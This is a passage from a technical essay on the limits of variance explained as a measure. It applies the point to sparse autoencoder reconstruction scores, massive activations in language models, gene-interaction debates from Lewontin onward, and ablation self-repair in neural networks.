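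The law concerns the best possible prediction of $Y$ from $X$, which is the average of $Y$ among cases with that $X$. Researchers usually score one particular model $f(X)$ instead, and its error has an extra part:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(Y-f(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{Var}(Y\mid X)] + \mathbb{E}\,[(\mathbb{E}\,[Y\mid X]-f(X))^2]$$

The last term is the model's misfit, so a model can score lower than the share of variance that $X$ could explain, but not higher. For example, if $Y = X^2$ and $X$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, then $X$ determines $Y$ and explains 100 per cent of its variance, but the best straight line through these points is flat and explains none of it.

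Estimates from limited data can also be too high. If every value of $X$ occurs only once, a flexible enough model can memorise each $Y$ and score 100 per cent without learning any real relationship between $X$ and $Y$. Computing the score on data that the model has not seen avoids this problem.

For a sparse autoencoder, $Y$ is the activation vector, $X$ is the set of latent activations, and $f$ is the decoder, which adds up the latents' directions. A different decoder might recover more from the same latents, so the score is a lower bound on the information they contain about the activation.

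An SAE also computes its latents from the activation it has to predict. The equivalent in a regression would be to include the dependent variable as a predictor, which King (1986) points out in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* gives an $R^2$ of 1. Only the limit on active latents keeps an SAE from doing much the same, so its score means little unless the researchers also report how many latents were active.

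### Dependence on the spread of the data

King describes two scatter plots that the political scientist Christopher Achen published in 1977. The points lie equally close to the regression line in both, so the typical prediction error is the same. But $X$ varies more in the second plot, so $R^2$ is 0.5 there and only 0.2 in the first. A line with a slope of 1 and a residual variance of 4 would give these values if $X$ had a variance of 1 in the first plot and 4 in the second. The line would then explain 1/(1 + 4) of the variance in $Y$ in the first plot and 4/(4 + 4) in the second.

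A single point can have the same effect. King gives three points, with $X$ values of 2, 4 and 4 and $Y$ values of 5, 5 and 6. The regression line has a slope of 0.25 and explains 25 per cent of the variance. King then adds a fourth point at $X = 20$ and $Y = 9.5$, exactly on the line. The slope does not change, and the line fits the first three points no better, but it now explains 96 per cent of the variance.

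A share of variance can still correctly answer a question about the population it describes. Where nearly everyone gets enough vitamin C, differences in vitamin C explain little of the variation in health. This is useful to a doctor deciding what to test for, even though a severe deficiency is as harmful as ever. It is a mistake to apply the percentage to a population with a different spread. Achen later recommended instead reporting the typical size of the residuals in the units of $Y$. In the example with a residual variance of 4, that size is 2 in both plots.

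### Squared units

Variance is measured in squared units, which makes small effects look smaller than they are. Del Giudice (2021), in *Are we comparing apples or squared apples?*, gives the example of two quantities with a correlation of 0.3. A change of one standard deviation in the first predicts a change of 0.3 standard deviations in the second, but the share of variance explained is only 9 per cent. If the correlation is 0.6, the predicted change doubles, but the share of variance explained quadruples to 36 per cent. Del Giudice therefore recommends comparing effects by the square root of the ratio between their shares.

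Squaring also makes the unexplained variance look small. If an SAE explains 90 per cent of the variance, its typical error is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32 per cent, of the activations' typical distance from their mean. If it explains 99 per cent, its typical error is still 10 per cent of that distance.

Statisticians use variances because they add up. If two uncorrelated predictors explain 9 and 36 per cent of the variance, together they explain 45 per cent, but their correlations with the outcome, 0.3 and 0.6, do not add up this way. Some quantities in the real world are also proportional to a share of variance. Del Giudice gives the example of selective breeding, where the change from one generation to the next is proportional to heritability, the share of a trait's variance associated with genetic differences.

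### Prediction and intervention

One variable can explain a large share of the variance in another without having any causal effect on it. If one switch controls two lamps, the state of the first lamp explains 100 per cent of the variance in the second, but unscrewing the first bulb doesn't affect the second. Similarly, an SAE latent can match something in the activations that the later layers never use. Only an intervention, such as ablating the latent, can show whether they use it.

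A variable can also have a large effect while explaining a tiny share of the variance. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a page of teaching notes, cites a 1990 paper by Robert Rosenthal on aspirin. The drug cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half but explained only 0.11 per cent of the variance in who had one. Heart attacks were rare in both groups, so knowing who took aspirin hardly helped predict who would have one.

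The essay *We should measure effect sizes on substantively important scales* discusses a less extreme case, a score computed from people's DNA that predicts whether they go to university. The proportion who go rises from about 20 per cent among people with the lowest scores to about 50 per cent among those with the highest, yet $R^2$ is only 0.04. The two figures are consistent. If the proportion rises evenly from 20 to 50 per cent over ten equal groups, the variance between the groups is 0.009 and the total variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.228, which gives a ratio of 0.04. By the essay's estimate, only about half of the difference is causal, but even that half would matter a great deal to most parents.

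The essay also describes a hypothetical drug that adds exactly one year to the life of everyone who takes it. If half the people in each of two communities take the drug, it explains 0.25 per cent of the variance in lifespan where the standard deviation would otherwise be 10 years, but only 0.06 per cent where it would be 20 years, even though the benefit is the same.

The essay replies to Eric Turkheimer, a behaviour geneticist who regards effects with such a low $R^2$ as trivial and objects that a graph of group averages leaves out the variation between individuals. Turkheimer has a good point about prediction, since the score is little help in predicting whether a particular child will go to university, and $R^2$ correctly reflects this. But $R^2$ is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody changed the predictor.

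### Small shares that add up

The best-known defence of small percentages comes from baseball. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in a single at bat, a batter's one turn to hit the ball, comes from differences in skill among major-league players. The outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Batting averages have a mean of about 0.270 and a standard deviation of about 0.025, so the share is

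$$\frac{0.025^2}{0.270\times(1-0.270)} = 0.0032$$

or about a third of 1 per cent. Abelson put the question to staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, all of whom knew the concept of variance explained. The median of their 61 answers was 25 per cent.

Skill matters more over a season than in one at bat, because its small effect recurs every time while luck averages out. James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University, wrote a reply in 1986 that gives the formula for the average of $m$ at bats:

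$$\text{share}(m) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_e^2/m}$$

Here $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the players' true averages, 0.025, and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of a single outcome for a given player, about 0.443. Over 400 at bats the share rises to about 55 per cent.

Hanley thought Abelson had drawn the wrong lesson. Single yes-or-no events are hard to predict even when the underlying probabilities differ greatly. If 1 per cent of non-smokers and 9 per cent of smokers developed lung cancer, and half the population smoked, smoking would explain only 3.4 per cent of the variance. Hanley advised averaging many observations first and then asking what explains the differences, instead of measuring a tiny share and hoping it adds up. Abelson himself held that a small share should be taken seriously only where the effect accumulates.

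A language model computes thousands of activation vectors while it writes a long answer. A direction that explains 0.3 per cent of the variance in each could still have a large effect on the whole answer if it pushes the text the same way each time. The baseball argument does not apply if the direction's effects cancel out or if it matters at only one token.

### What the measure does well

King's guide mostly criticizes $R^2$, but King allows one direct use of it, comparing equations that have different predictors and the same dependent variable. The total variance is the same for each equation, so the one with the higher $R^2$ has the smaller error. In *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference* (1991), King accepted several qualifications from another political scientist, Robert Luskin, who had described ways to get useful information from $R^2$.

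SAE research often meets King's condition, because SAEs trained on the same activations share a denominator for variance explained, as they do for loss recovered. Scores are harder to compare across models or layers, where the denominators differ. Variance explained takes less compute than loss recovered because it doesn't require running the later layers, and it covers every dimension of the activation vector at once.

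### Massive activations

Many language models have an equivalent of King's fourth data point. At a few token positions, often including the first in a passage, some dimensions of the residual stream take enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. Early MLP layers write these values, which can be almost the same whatever the text is about. They mark certain tokens as attention sinks, which later attention heads attend to regardless of what the tokens mean.

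Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how these values affect reconstruction scores in ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, and Gemma-2-2B and 9B. For each model, they collected residual-stream activations from a middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They then trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the most active latents on each token (here 64) and set the rest to zero. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation had dimensions.

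The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. It accounts for between about 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in these models, more than one might expect when activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Delisle and Tan call everything outside that direction "content".

The effect on the score follows from Pythagoras' theorem. A squared error is the sum of its squared part along the first component and its squared part at right angles to it. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, dividing by the total variance gives

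$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs reproduce the first component almost perfectly, so $\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}}$ is close to zero, and

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan call the right-hand side the dominance factor. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2 per cent in the nine models for which they report it.

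In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888 per cent, so the factor is about 890. The SAE explains 99.96 per cent of the variance. Multiplying the unexplained 0.037 per cent by 890 gives 33 per cent of the content. The table gives results on Wikipedia text that was not in the SAEs' training data.

| Model | Share of variance in the first component | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained | Ratio of the two unexplained shares |
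|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 per cent | 99.96 per cent | 33.0 per cent | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 per cent | 99.56 per cent | 14.1 per cent | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 per cent | 99.17 per cent | 25.5 per cent | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 per cent | 99.14 per cent | 22.7 per cent | 26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 per cent | 98.72 per cent | 28.4 per cent | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 per cent | 98.97 per cent | 14.9 per cent | 14 |
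| Pythia-70M | 81.9 per cent | 97.96 per cent | 11.3 per cent | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 per cent | 95.33 per cent | 20.8 per cent | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 per cent | 93.33 per cent | 21.7 per cent | 3.3 |

Qwen's SAE ranks first of the nine by total variance explained but last by content. Gemma-2-9B's ranks last by the total and fifth by content, and Pythia-70M's ranks seventh by the total and first by content. Ranking SAEs across models by total variance explained therefore mostly ranks the models by the size of their massive activations.

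A simple reconstruction of Qwen's activations that keeps only one number per token, the position along the first principal component, and holds everything else at its mean would explain 99.89 per cent of the variance. The SAE explains 99.96 per cent, which looks perfect against a baseline of zero but closes only about two-thirds of the gap between the simple reconstruction and 100 per cent.

The SAEs find real structure in the content. Delisle and Tan compared them with a method that describes each activation using the 64 further principal components most useful for that token. In Qwen, this method left 47 per cent of the content variance unexplained, while the SAE left 32 per cent on the same data. In GPT-2, the method left 36 per cent and the SAE left 14 per cent.

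### Removing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call a bypass, is to subtract each activation's part along the first component and train the SAE on the rest. When they splice the reconstruction into the model, they add the subtracted part back, so the later layers still receive the signal that their attention sinks depend on.

In Qwen, the bypass cut the unexplained share of content from 33.0 to 21.8 per cent. Splicing raised the loss by 0.065 nats with the bypass, compared with 0.115 without it, a reduction of 44 per cent. This reduction raises the compute-equivalent score from about 42 to about 61 per cent, based on a rough conversion with the 2022 Chinchilla constants.

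The improvement was largest on the tokens with massive activations. On these tokens, the standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions at least partly aligned with the first component, leaving almost none for the content. In Qwen, these tokens make up less than 2 per cent of the text but accounted for two-thirds of the reduction in error. The bypass carries one extra number per token, but when Delisle and Tan allowed it only 63 latents to compensate, it kept 99 per cent of the gain in Qwen and 68 to 80 per cent in three other models.

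The gains were modest in models other than Qwen. Content error fell by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent, and the increase in loss from splicing fell by 0.6 to 11 per cent. For most models, the main benefit is therefore a more informative score. The bypass also made the most influential latents much more repeatable between training runs. In the models where those latents had been less repeatable than the rest of the dictionary, the share of the top 50 that also appeared in a second run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

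For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest an easier fix: excluding latents aligned with the first component from any ranking by importance. They tested it by editing five of the top 50 latents to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With the corrected ranking, it worked in 9, 32 and 4 per cent of cases respectively. Variance explained is the same for both rankings because they use the same SAE, even though only the corrected ranking found latents that could switch the verb.

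Better reconstruction did not help with every task. Delisle and Tan also trained simple classifiers on 20 latents from each SAE to detect properties such as a review's sentiment. The bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

The content score ignores a direction that the model relies on. Earlier research found that removing single weights responsible for massive activations can severely damage a language model. The bypass copies this direction without explaining it, so understanding attention sinks would require studying it separately. The content score still weights the remaining directions by their variance, regardless of how important they are to later layers.

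Whitening, which rescales every direction to have roughly equal variance, addresses this second weakness. When Delisle and Tan tried it on Qwen, content error fell by 39 per cent, about as much as with the bypass. Total error rose to 2.4 times its standard value, so someone who looked only at variance explained would have rejected the change.

### When the correction is needed

The size of the problem depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Delisle and Tan compared total and content error in several public collections of SAEs. The typical content-to-total ratio was below 1.06 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 for Qwen Scope. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each token's activation to a standard size before encoding it, which removes most of the outliers' influence. The GPT-2 ratio is 10.9 when measured on the original activations.

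Qwen Scope's developers removed activations of extreme size during training but did not state their cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried three plausible cutoffs, each of which excluded about 0.8 per cent of the activations at the layers they tested. The ratio fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03, so the meaning of the score depends heavily on whether these few activations are included.

In some models, leaving out the first token of each passage is enough to stop the first component from dominating the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers that component's share from 97 per cent to 3. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7 per cent because massive activations also occur at other positions. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93 to 94 per cent at layers 3 and 12 but only 11 per cent at the last layer.

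Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, which turns pictures into vectors, the first component accounts for 96 per cent of the variance, and SAEs left 1.3 per cent of the total variance unexplained but 34 per cent of the content. Giving the model extra tokens, called registers, to hold the massive values lowered that component's share to about 4 per cent and nearly closed the gap between the two scores.

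### Rival definitions of the fraction unexplained

Researchers also use the name "fraction of variance unexplained" for different formulas. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, drew attention to this in an online post after the difference had spoiled one of his own comparisons. The conventional definition, used so far, divides one average over all tokens by another. Two widely used software packages, SAELens and SAEBench, instead divided for each token separately and averaged the results:

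$$\text{FVU}_{\text{per token}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}\right]$$

A third version computes the fraction for each dimension of the activation vector and averages over dimensions.

The first two can differ widely when there are outliers. For example, a reconstruction might have a squared error of 30 on each of 100 tokens, with a squared distance from the mean of 100 for 99 of them and 490,100 for the last. The conventional definition gives 3,000/500,000, or 0.6 per cent unexplained, so the reconstruction explains 99.4 per cent of the variance. The average of separate ratios gives 29.7 per cent unexplained and 70.3 per cent explained, because the outlier counts as only one token among a hundred.

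The average of ratios has drawbacks as a remedy for massive activations. Heimersheim points out that it gives more weight to tokens near the mean, where even a small error is large relative to the token's distance from it. He and Lucius Bushnaq could not think of a natural quantity that it measures. It also doesn't fit the law of total variance, so the unexplained share does not split neatly into parts along different directions.

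When Heimersheim plotted a set of SAEs by both definitions, the two scores were roughly proportional within each layer, but the ratio differed between layers. The two definitions would therefore rank SAEs at the same layer in much the same order, but comparing a score from one definition with a score from the other can be misleading.

### Sparse autoencoders and plain clustering

Heimersheim had made this mistake in an experiment on what a high score implies about SAEs. SAEs could compress activations with 512 dimensions into about 100 active latents and still explain most of the variance, which he had taken as fairly strong evidence for them. That result might mean that the activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, as the theory behind SAEs holds. But the activations might also just fall into clusters, in which case a much simpler method should score well too.

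The simpler method was k-means clustering, which sorts activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. It therefore resembles an SAE with one active latent. Heimersheim applied it to layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, using about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the dictionary sizes of public SAEs for those layers.

He first reported that clustering explained up to 90 per cent of the variance, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents matched it. This would have reflected badly on SAEs, but the two sets of scores used different formulas. He had computed the clustering scores with something close to the conventional formula and taken the SAE scores from a website that used the average of ratios. He had also forgotten to subtract the mean in his denominator, which raised the clustering scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. He describes the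 mismatch of definitions as the major error and the missing subtraction as a minor one.

With the conventional definition for both methods, clustering explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance, which was comparable to basic SAEs but below the better ones, which often exceeded 90 per cent. Heimersheim now regards the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs. He describes it as a weekend experiment, notes that the SAEs may have been weak, and suggests that one might expect 16,000 clusters to cover such a space quite well.

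Delisle and Tan's measurements suggest another reason why clustering did so well. They studied the same site, layer 3 of Pythia-70M, and found that the first principal component accounts for 82 per cent of the variance. Clustering can capture most of that variance by separating tokens with massive activations from the rest. Heimersheim's figures support this. In a variant of his experiment, he reproduced the first component exactly and clustered only what was left. With about 4,000 clusters, this raised the score at layer 3 only from 85.7 to 86.0 per cent, so plain clustering must already have reproduced that component almost perfectly.

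If the first component had the same share of the variance on Heimersheim's text, clustering explained only about (86 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 22 per cent, of the variance outside that component. Delisle and Tan's SAE with 64 active latents explained 89 per cent at this site. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different text, but the gap is far wider than the one in total variance explained, which was 86 per cent for clustering and 98 per cent for the SAE.

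## Why shares of variance do not describe a mechanism with interactions

When causes interact, their shares of variance depend on how common each cause is, so a single mechanism can produce very different percentages. The shares can still look like a list of how much each cause contributes, because they add up to 100 per cent. Geneticists have argued about this problem for fifty years, and it also arises when researchers ablate or replace several parts of a language model.

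### Lewontin's argument

The classic statement of the problem is Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). Lewontin, a population geneticist, argued that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But when one man only prepares mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is an absurd way to divide the credit. He thought it was also absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

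Researchers usually avoid this difficulty by changing the question. They divide up the variation in height across a population instead of the height of one person. Analysis of variance writes each individual's deviation from the population mean $\mu$ as a sum:

$$Y-\mu = (G-\mu)+(E-\mu)+GE+e$$

Here $G$ is the average outcome for individuals with the same genotype, and $E$ is the average for individuals in the same environment. $GE$ is the interaction, which is what those two averages together do not predict, and $e$ is noise. Lewontin objected that $G$ depends on which environments the population lives in, and $E$ on which genotypes it contains. He called the result a "local" analysis.

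For example, suppose a field contains equal numbers of two strains of a plant. The first grows to 10 cm at any temperature. The second grows to 4 cm in cold spots, 10 cm in mild ones and 16 cm in warm ones. In both strains, 80 per cent of the plants are in mild spots, 10 per cent in cold ones and 10 per cent in warm ones. Both strains then average 10 cm, so strain explains none of the variance in height. Temperature explains half of it, and the interaction between strain and temperature explains the other half.

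Strain still matters a great deal. The total variance of 3.6 cm² would fall to zero if the grower planted only the first strain, and double to 7.2 cm² if the grower planted only the second. Moving every plant to a warm spot would remove all variation in temperature but raise the total variance to 9 cm². Removing a source of variance can therefore increase the total, a point Lewontin also made using graphs.

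To predict such changes, a grower needs to know the height of each strain at each temperature, which geneticists call the norm of reaction. Lewontin made an exception for additive effects, where the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so the average effects hold in any population. But he warned that finding little interaction in an analysis does not justify assuming additivity, because a population that lives in a narrow range of environments usually shows much less interaction than it would across the full range.

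Lewontin argued mainly against the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. A trait can have a heritability of 1 in one population and still respond completely to a simple change in the environment. If this were impossible, he noted, nobody could treat an inborn error of metabolism.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects, such as the average yield at a location, from measurable factors at that location. This criticism suggests that shares of variance are even less informative, since we cannot tell from a large effect of location which property of the location produced it.

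### A trait that needs two genes

Suppose an organism has a trait exactly when it carries variant A of one gene and variant B of another. Each organism has one copy of each gene, each variant has frequency $p$, and the two occur independently. If the trait counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, its mean is $p^2$ and its variance is $p^2(1-p^2)$.

An additive model gives each variant a fixed effect and sums the effects. Organisms without A never have the trait, while those with A have it whenever they also carry B, so the average effect of A is $p$. The presence of A has variance $p(1-p)$, so A contributes $p^2\cdot p(1-p)$ to the additive variance, and B contributes the same. The additive share is therefore

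$$\frac{2p^3(1-p)}{p^2(1-p^2)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The table compares this trait with an exclusive-or trait, which appears in organisms that carry exactly one of the two variants.

| Frequency of each variant | Additive share, trait needs both variants | Additive share, trait needs exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 0.5 | 67 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 0.9 | 95 per cent | 78 per cent |

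The mechanism is the same in every row of a column. At a frequency of 0.9, 81 per cent of organisms carry both variants, 18 per cent lack one and 1 per cent lack both. The additive model subtracts a penalty for each missing variant, which works well except for the organisms that lack both, where it subtracts the penalty twice. The model scores 95 per cent because the organisms that would reveal the interaction are rare.

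The two genes' shares of the variance are just as unstable. If A has a frequency of 0.9 and B a frequency of 0.1, A explains 1 per cent of the variance, B explains 89 per cent, and the interaction explains the remaining 10 per cent. Swapping the frequencies swaps the genes' shares, although the trait needs both variants in either case.

With the exclusive-or trait at a frequency of 0.5, half of the organisms with A have the trait, and so do half of those without A. A therefore has no average effect, and neither does B, even though together they completely determine the trait. Adding or removing A would change the trait in every organism, but half would gain it and half would lose it.

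### Additive variance and gene action

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, found that additive variance typically makes up more than half of the genetic variance in real populations, and often nearly all of it. Part of their evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if genetic effects were purely additive, identical twins' correlation would be twice as high as fraternal twins'. Interactions would make the ratio larger, because fraternal twins share both members of an interacting pair only about a quarter of the time.

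Across 86 traits measured in Australian twins, the average correlations were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, a ratio of two. Interactions would raise this ratio and a shared family environment would lower it, so the two effects could cancel out. Hill and colleagues thought this was possible but unlikely.

Hill and colleagues also showed why interacting genes would produce mostly additive variance. In most populations, one version of a gene is much rarer than the other. If B is rare in the exclusive-or example, nearly every organism with A has the trait and nearly every one without A lacks it, so the effect of A is almost constant. They calculated the additive share for a similar trait in organisms with two copies of each gene. It was zero when both variants had a frequency of 0.5 and 88 per cent when both had a frequency of 0.1. Averaged over the frequencies expected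 from mutation and chance in a population of 1,000, the share was 92 per cent.

When both variants are rare, the trait that needs them has an additive share of only 18 per cent, but it hardly ever appears and so adds little to the total variance. If many pairs of genes worked this way, with variant frequencies spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, their average additive variance would be 1/9 and their average total variance 5/36. The additive share would then be 80 per cent, even though no gene would have an effect without its partner.

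The geneticist Sasha Gusev got a similar result from simulations in *Beneath the surface of the sum*, a post on the blog The Infinitesimal. Every simulated variant affected the trait only through its interactions with all the others, and the interactions varied randomly in size and direction. An additive model still recovered more than 80 per cent of the genetic variance when variant frequencies covered the full range. It recovered less than half only when every variant's frequency was below 20 per cent.

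Huang and Mackay (2016), in *Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, agree that additive variance is usually large but deny that this reveals how genes act. The standard method fits the additive effects first and assigns only the remaining variance to interactions. They reversed this order to show how much it matters. For a gene with two copies, the standard method codes genotypes as 0, 1 or 2, according to the number of copies of a variant. Their alternative codes them as 0, 2 and 2, which is correct if the variant is dominant, meaning that one copy has the same effect as two.

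When a variant has a frequency of 0.5, the additive coding captures two-thirds of the variance from a dominant gene, and the dominant coding captures the same share from an additive gene. Either coding could therefore make the wrong mechanism look like the main one.

Huang and Mackay then applied three codings to the heights of 5,497 people. One was additive, one treated the rarer version of every gene as recessive, and one paired variants at random and gave an effect only to the pairs. The recessive and paired codings each explained somewhat more of the variance in height than the additive one. Huang and Mackay argue that, with these codings, the usual reasoning from a large additive share would lead to the conclusion that additive effects don't matter. They do not believe that random pairs of genes control height, and they say their codings have no practical use.

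The two papers are compatible. Hill and colleagues explain why the additive share is large, and Huang and Mackay explain why a large share is poor evidence about mechanism. Breeders can still use additive variance to predict the response to selection without knowing the mechanism.

The mechanism matters more for interventions on individuals. Gusev simulated trying to lower a trait such as cholesterol by removing from each person the variant with the largest average effect. When the interactions involved only rare variants, which made the additive share low, removing a variant often raised the person's cholesterol instead, while removing interacting pairs reliably lowered it. When the additive share was high, both approaches mostly worked. A high additive share is therefore useful evidence about small changes within the population where it was measured, but it does not identify the mechanism.

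Researchers still disagree about how much genes interact. Gusev cites a study of about 3.6 million 23andMe customers that looked directly for interactions among some 1,000 variants associated with height and found none. Experiments on yeast, however, suggest that genes do interact. In *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, genetic differences explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variance in ten traits, but additive effects explained only 38 to 76 per cent. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability* (Hemani, Knott and Haley, 2013) argues that most of the genetic variance that survives natural selection is non-additive. Interactions can also inflate heritability estimates from twin studies, an effect known as phantom heritability.

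### Finding interactions inside a neural network

Interactions are easier to study in a neural network than in an organism, because researchers can compute the network's response to any input. Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) describes a test on simulated data. The company's researchers used 10,000 simulated organisms with 64 genes, each in one of two equally common forms, coded as −1 and +1. Five traits followed the formula

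$$P=\sum_i \beta_i x_i+\sum_{\text{pairs}}\beta_{ij}x_ix_j$$

where each gene belonged to at most one interacting pair. The additive share ranged from 100 per cent for the first trait to 12 per cent for the fifth. A network with two hidden layers learned to predict all five in organisms it had not seen, with an $R^2$ of 0.997 for the first and 0.970 for the fifth. The scores are nearly the same, although the first trait involves no interactions and the fifth consists mostly of them.

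The researchers then computed, for each organism, how sensitive the predicted trait was to each gene. They had built the network so that multiplying each sensitivity by the organism's value for that gene and adding the results gives the exact prediction. A linear explanation of any single prediction therefore scores 100 per cent. But the sensitivities change from one organism to the next. According to the formula, the sensitivity to gene $i$ should be $\beta_i+\beta_{ij}x_j$, which depends on the form of its partner gene $j$.

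Averaging a gene's sensitivity over many organisms gives its additive effect, and the variation around that average comes from its interactions. The averages closely matched the true additive effects for all five traits. Comparing the four possible combinations of each pair of genes also showed which genes interacted. The estimated interactions were about 86 per cent of their true size, which the researchers attribute to a penalty on large weights during training.

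In a second test, Arcadia Science added noise that made up 75 per cent of each trait's variance. The network's $R^2$ for the second trait was 0.154, less than the 0.197 that additive effects alone could have explained, so the score gave no sign that the network had learned about interactions. Arcadia Science reports that the sensitivities still recovered the effects surprisingly well.

Applying this method to a language model would be much harder. The researchers knew which 64 genes to examine and had only 2,016 pairs to compare. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 has 16 million latents, which form about 130 trillion pairs, and interactions in a language model may involve more than two latents.

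### Ablation effects and self-repair

When researchers ablate a language model's components one at a time, the shares of a behaviour that the ablations remove may not have a meaningful sum. If either of two attention heads can produce the behaviour alone, each gets 0 per cent of the credit, but if the behaviour needs both, each gets 100 per cent.

One component can also partly cancel another. Suppose a model scores the right answer 10 units above the wrong one. Component A adds 8 units to this margin, component B subtracts half of whatever A adds, and the rest of the model adds 6. Ablating A removes its 8 units but also B's subtraction of 4, so the margin falls only to 6. A's share is therefore 40 per cent, although A adds 8 units. Ablating B raises the margin to 14, so B's share is −40 per cent. The two shares sum to zero, yet ablating both components lowers the margin by 4 units.

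Researchers have found this kind of compensation in real models and call it self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model and found that another layer often made up for part of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the probability of the model's most likely token. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might make it more tolerant of damage.

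In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text and measured the result on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, an effect called self-repair, but the amount varied. Part of this self-repair came from a small set of neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written.

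Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it, as B opposes A in the example above. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that the model reacts to damage. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict.

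Ahmad and colleagues then changed the core neurons' activations gradually. They used a scale $\lambda$ that runs from 1, the normal activation, through 0, halfway between the two statements, to −1, the activation from the opposite statement. At each step they measured how much each later part $r$ contributed to the verdict. If a part switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay level and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a nearly straight line:

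$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, meaning the part contributed more towards the right verdict as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two others with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads the team could test on a different task also followed the pattern.

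If this account is right, self-repair is more predictable than it looked, and a researcher who knew the slopes could correct for it. It would also mean that the 53 to 57 per cent is a net figure, like the 40 per cent for component A, because the later parts were free to respond when the researchers measured it. Zero-ablation and mean ablation move the core to a different $\lambda$ on each prompt, so the amount of apparent repair depends on the kind of ablation as well as on the model.

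Joint effects are not necessarily additive even when the response to changing each part alone is linear. In models with two core neurons, small changes to both at once moved the later parts by more than the sum of the effects of changing each separately. The responses are also linear only for $\lambda$ between −1 and 1, and level off beyond that range. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task and measured the effect on one token. They also selected later parts that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion that oppose the core may be different elsewhere.

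### Splicing several layers at once

Spliced layers interact too, because the output of an SAE at one layer changes the input to the SAE at the next. Poduval and colleagues measure how far the joint damage departs from a simple sum with a quantity they call overinteraction. For a set of layers $S$, it is the loss added by splicing all of them together minus the sum of the losses added by splicing each alone:

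$$\text{OI}(S)=\big[\text{CE}(S)-\text{CE}(\emptyset)\big]-\sum_{\ell\in S}\big[\text{CE}(\{\ell\})-\text{CE}(\emptyset)\big]$$

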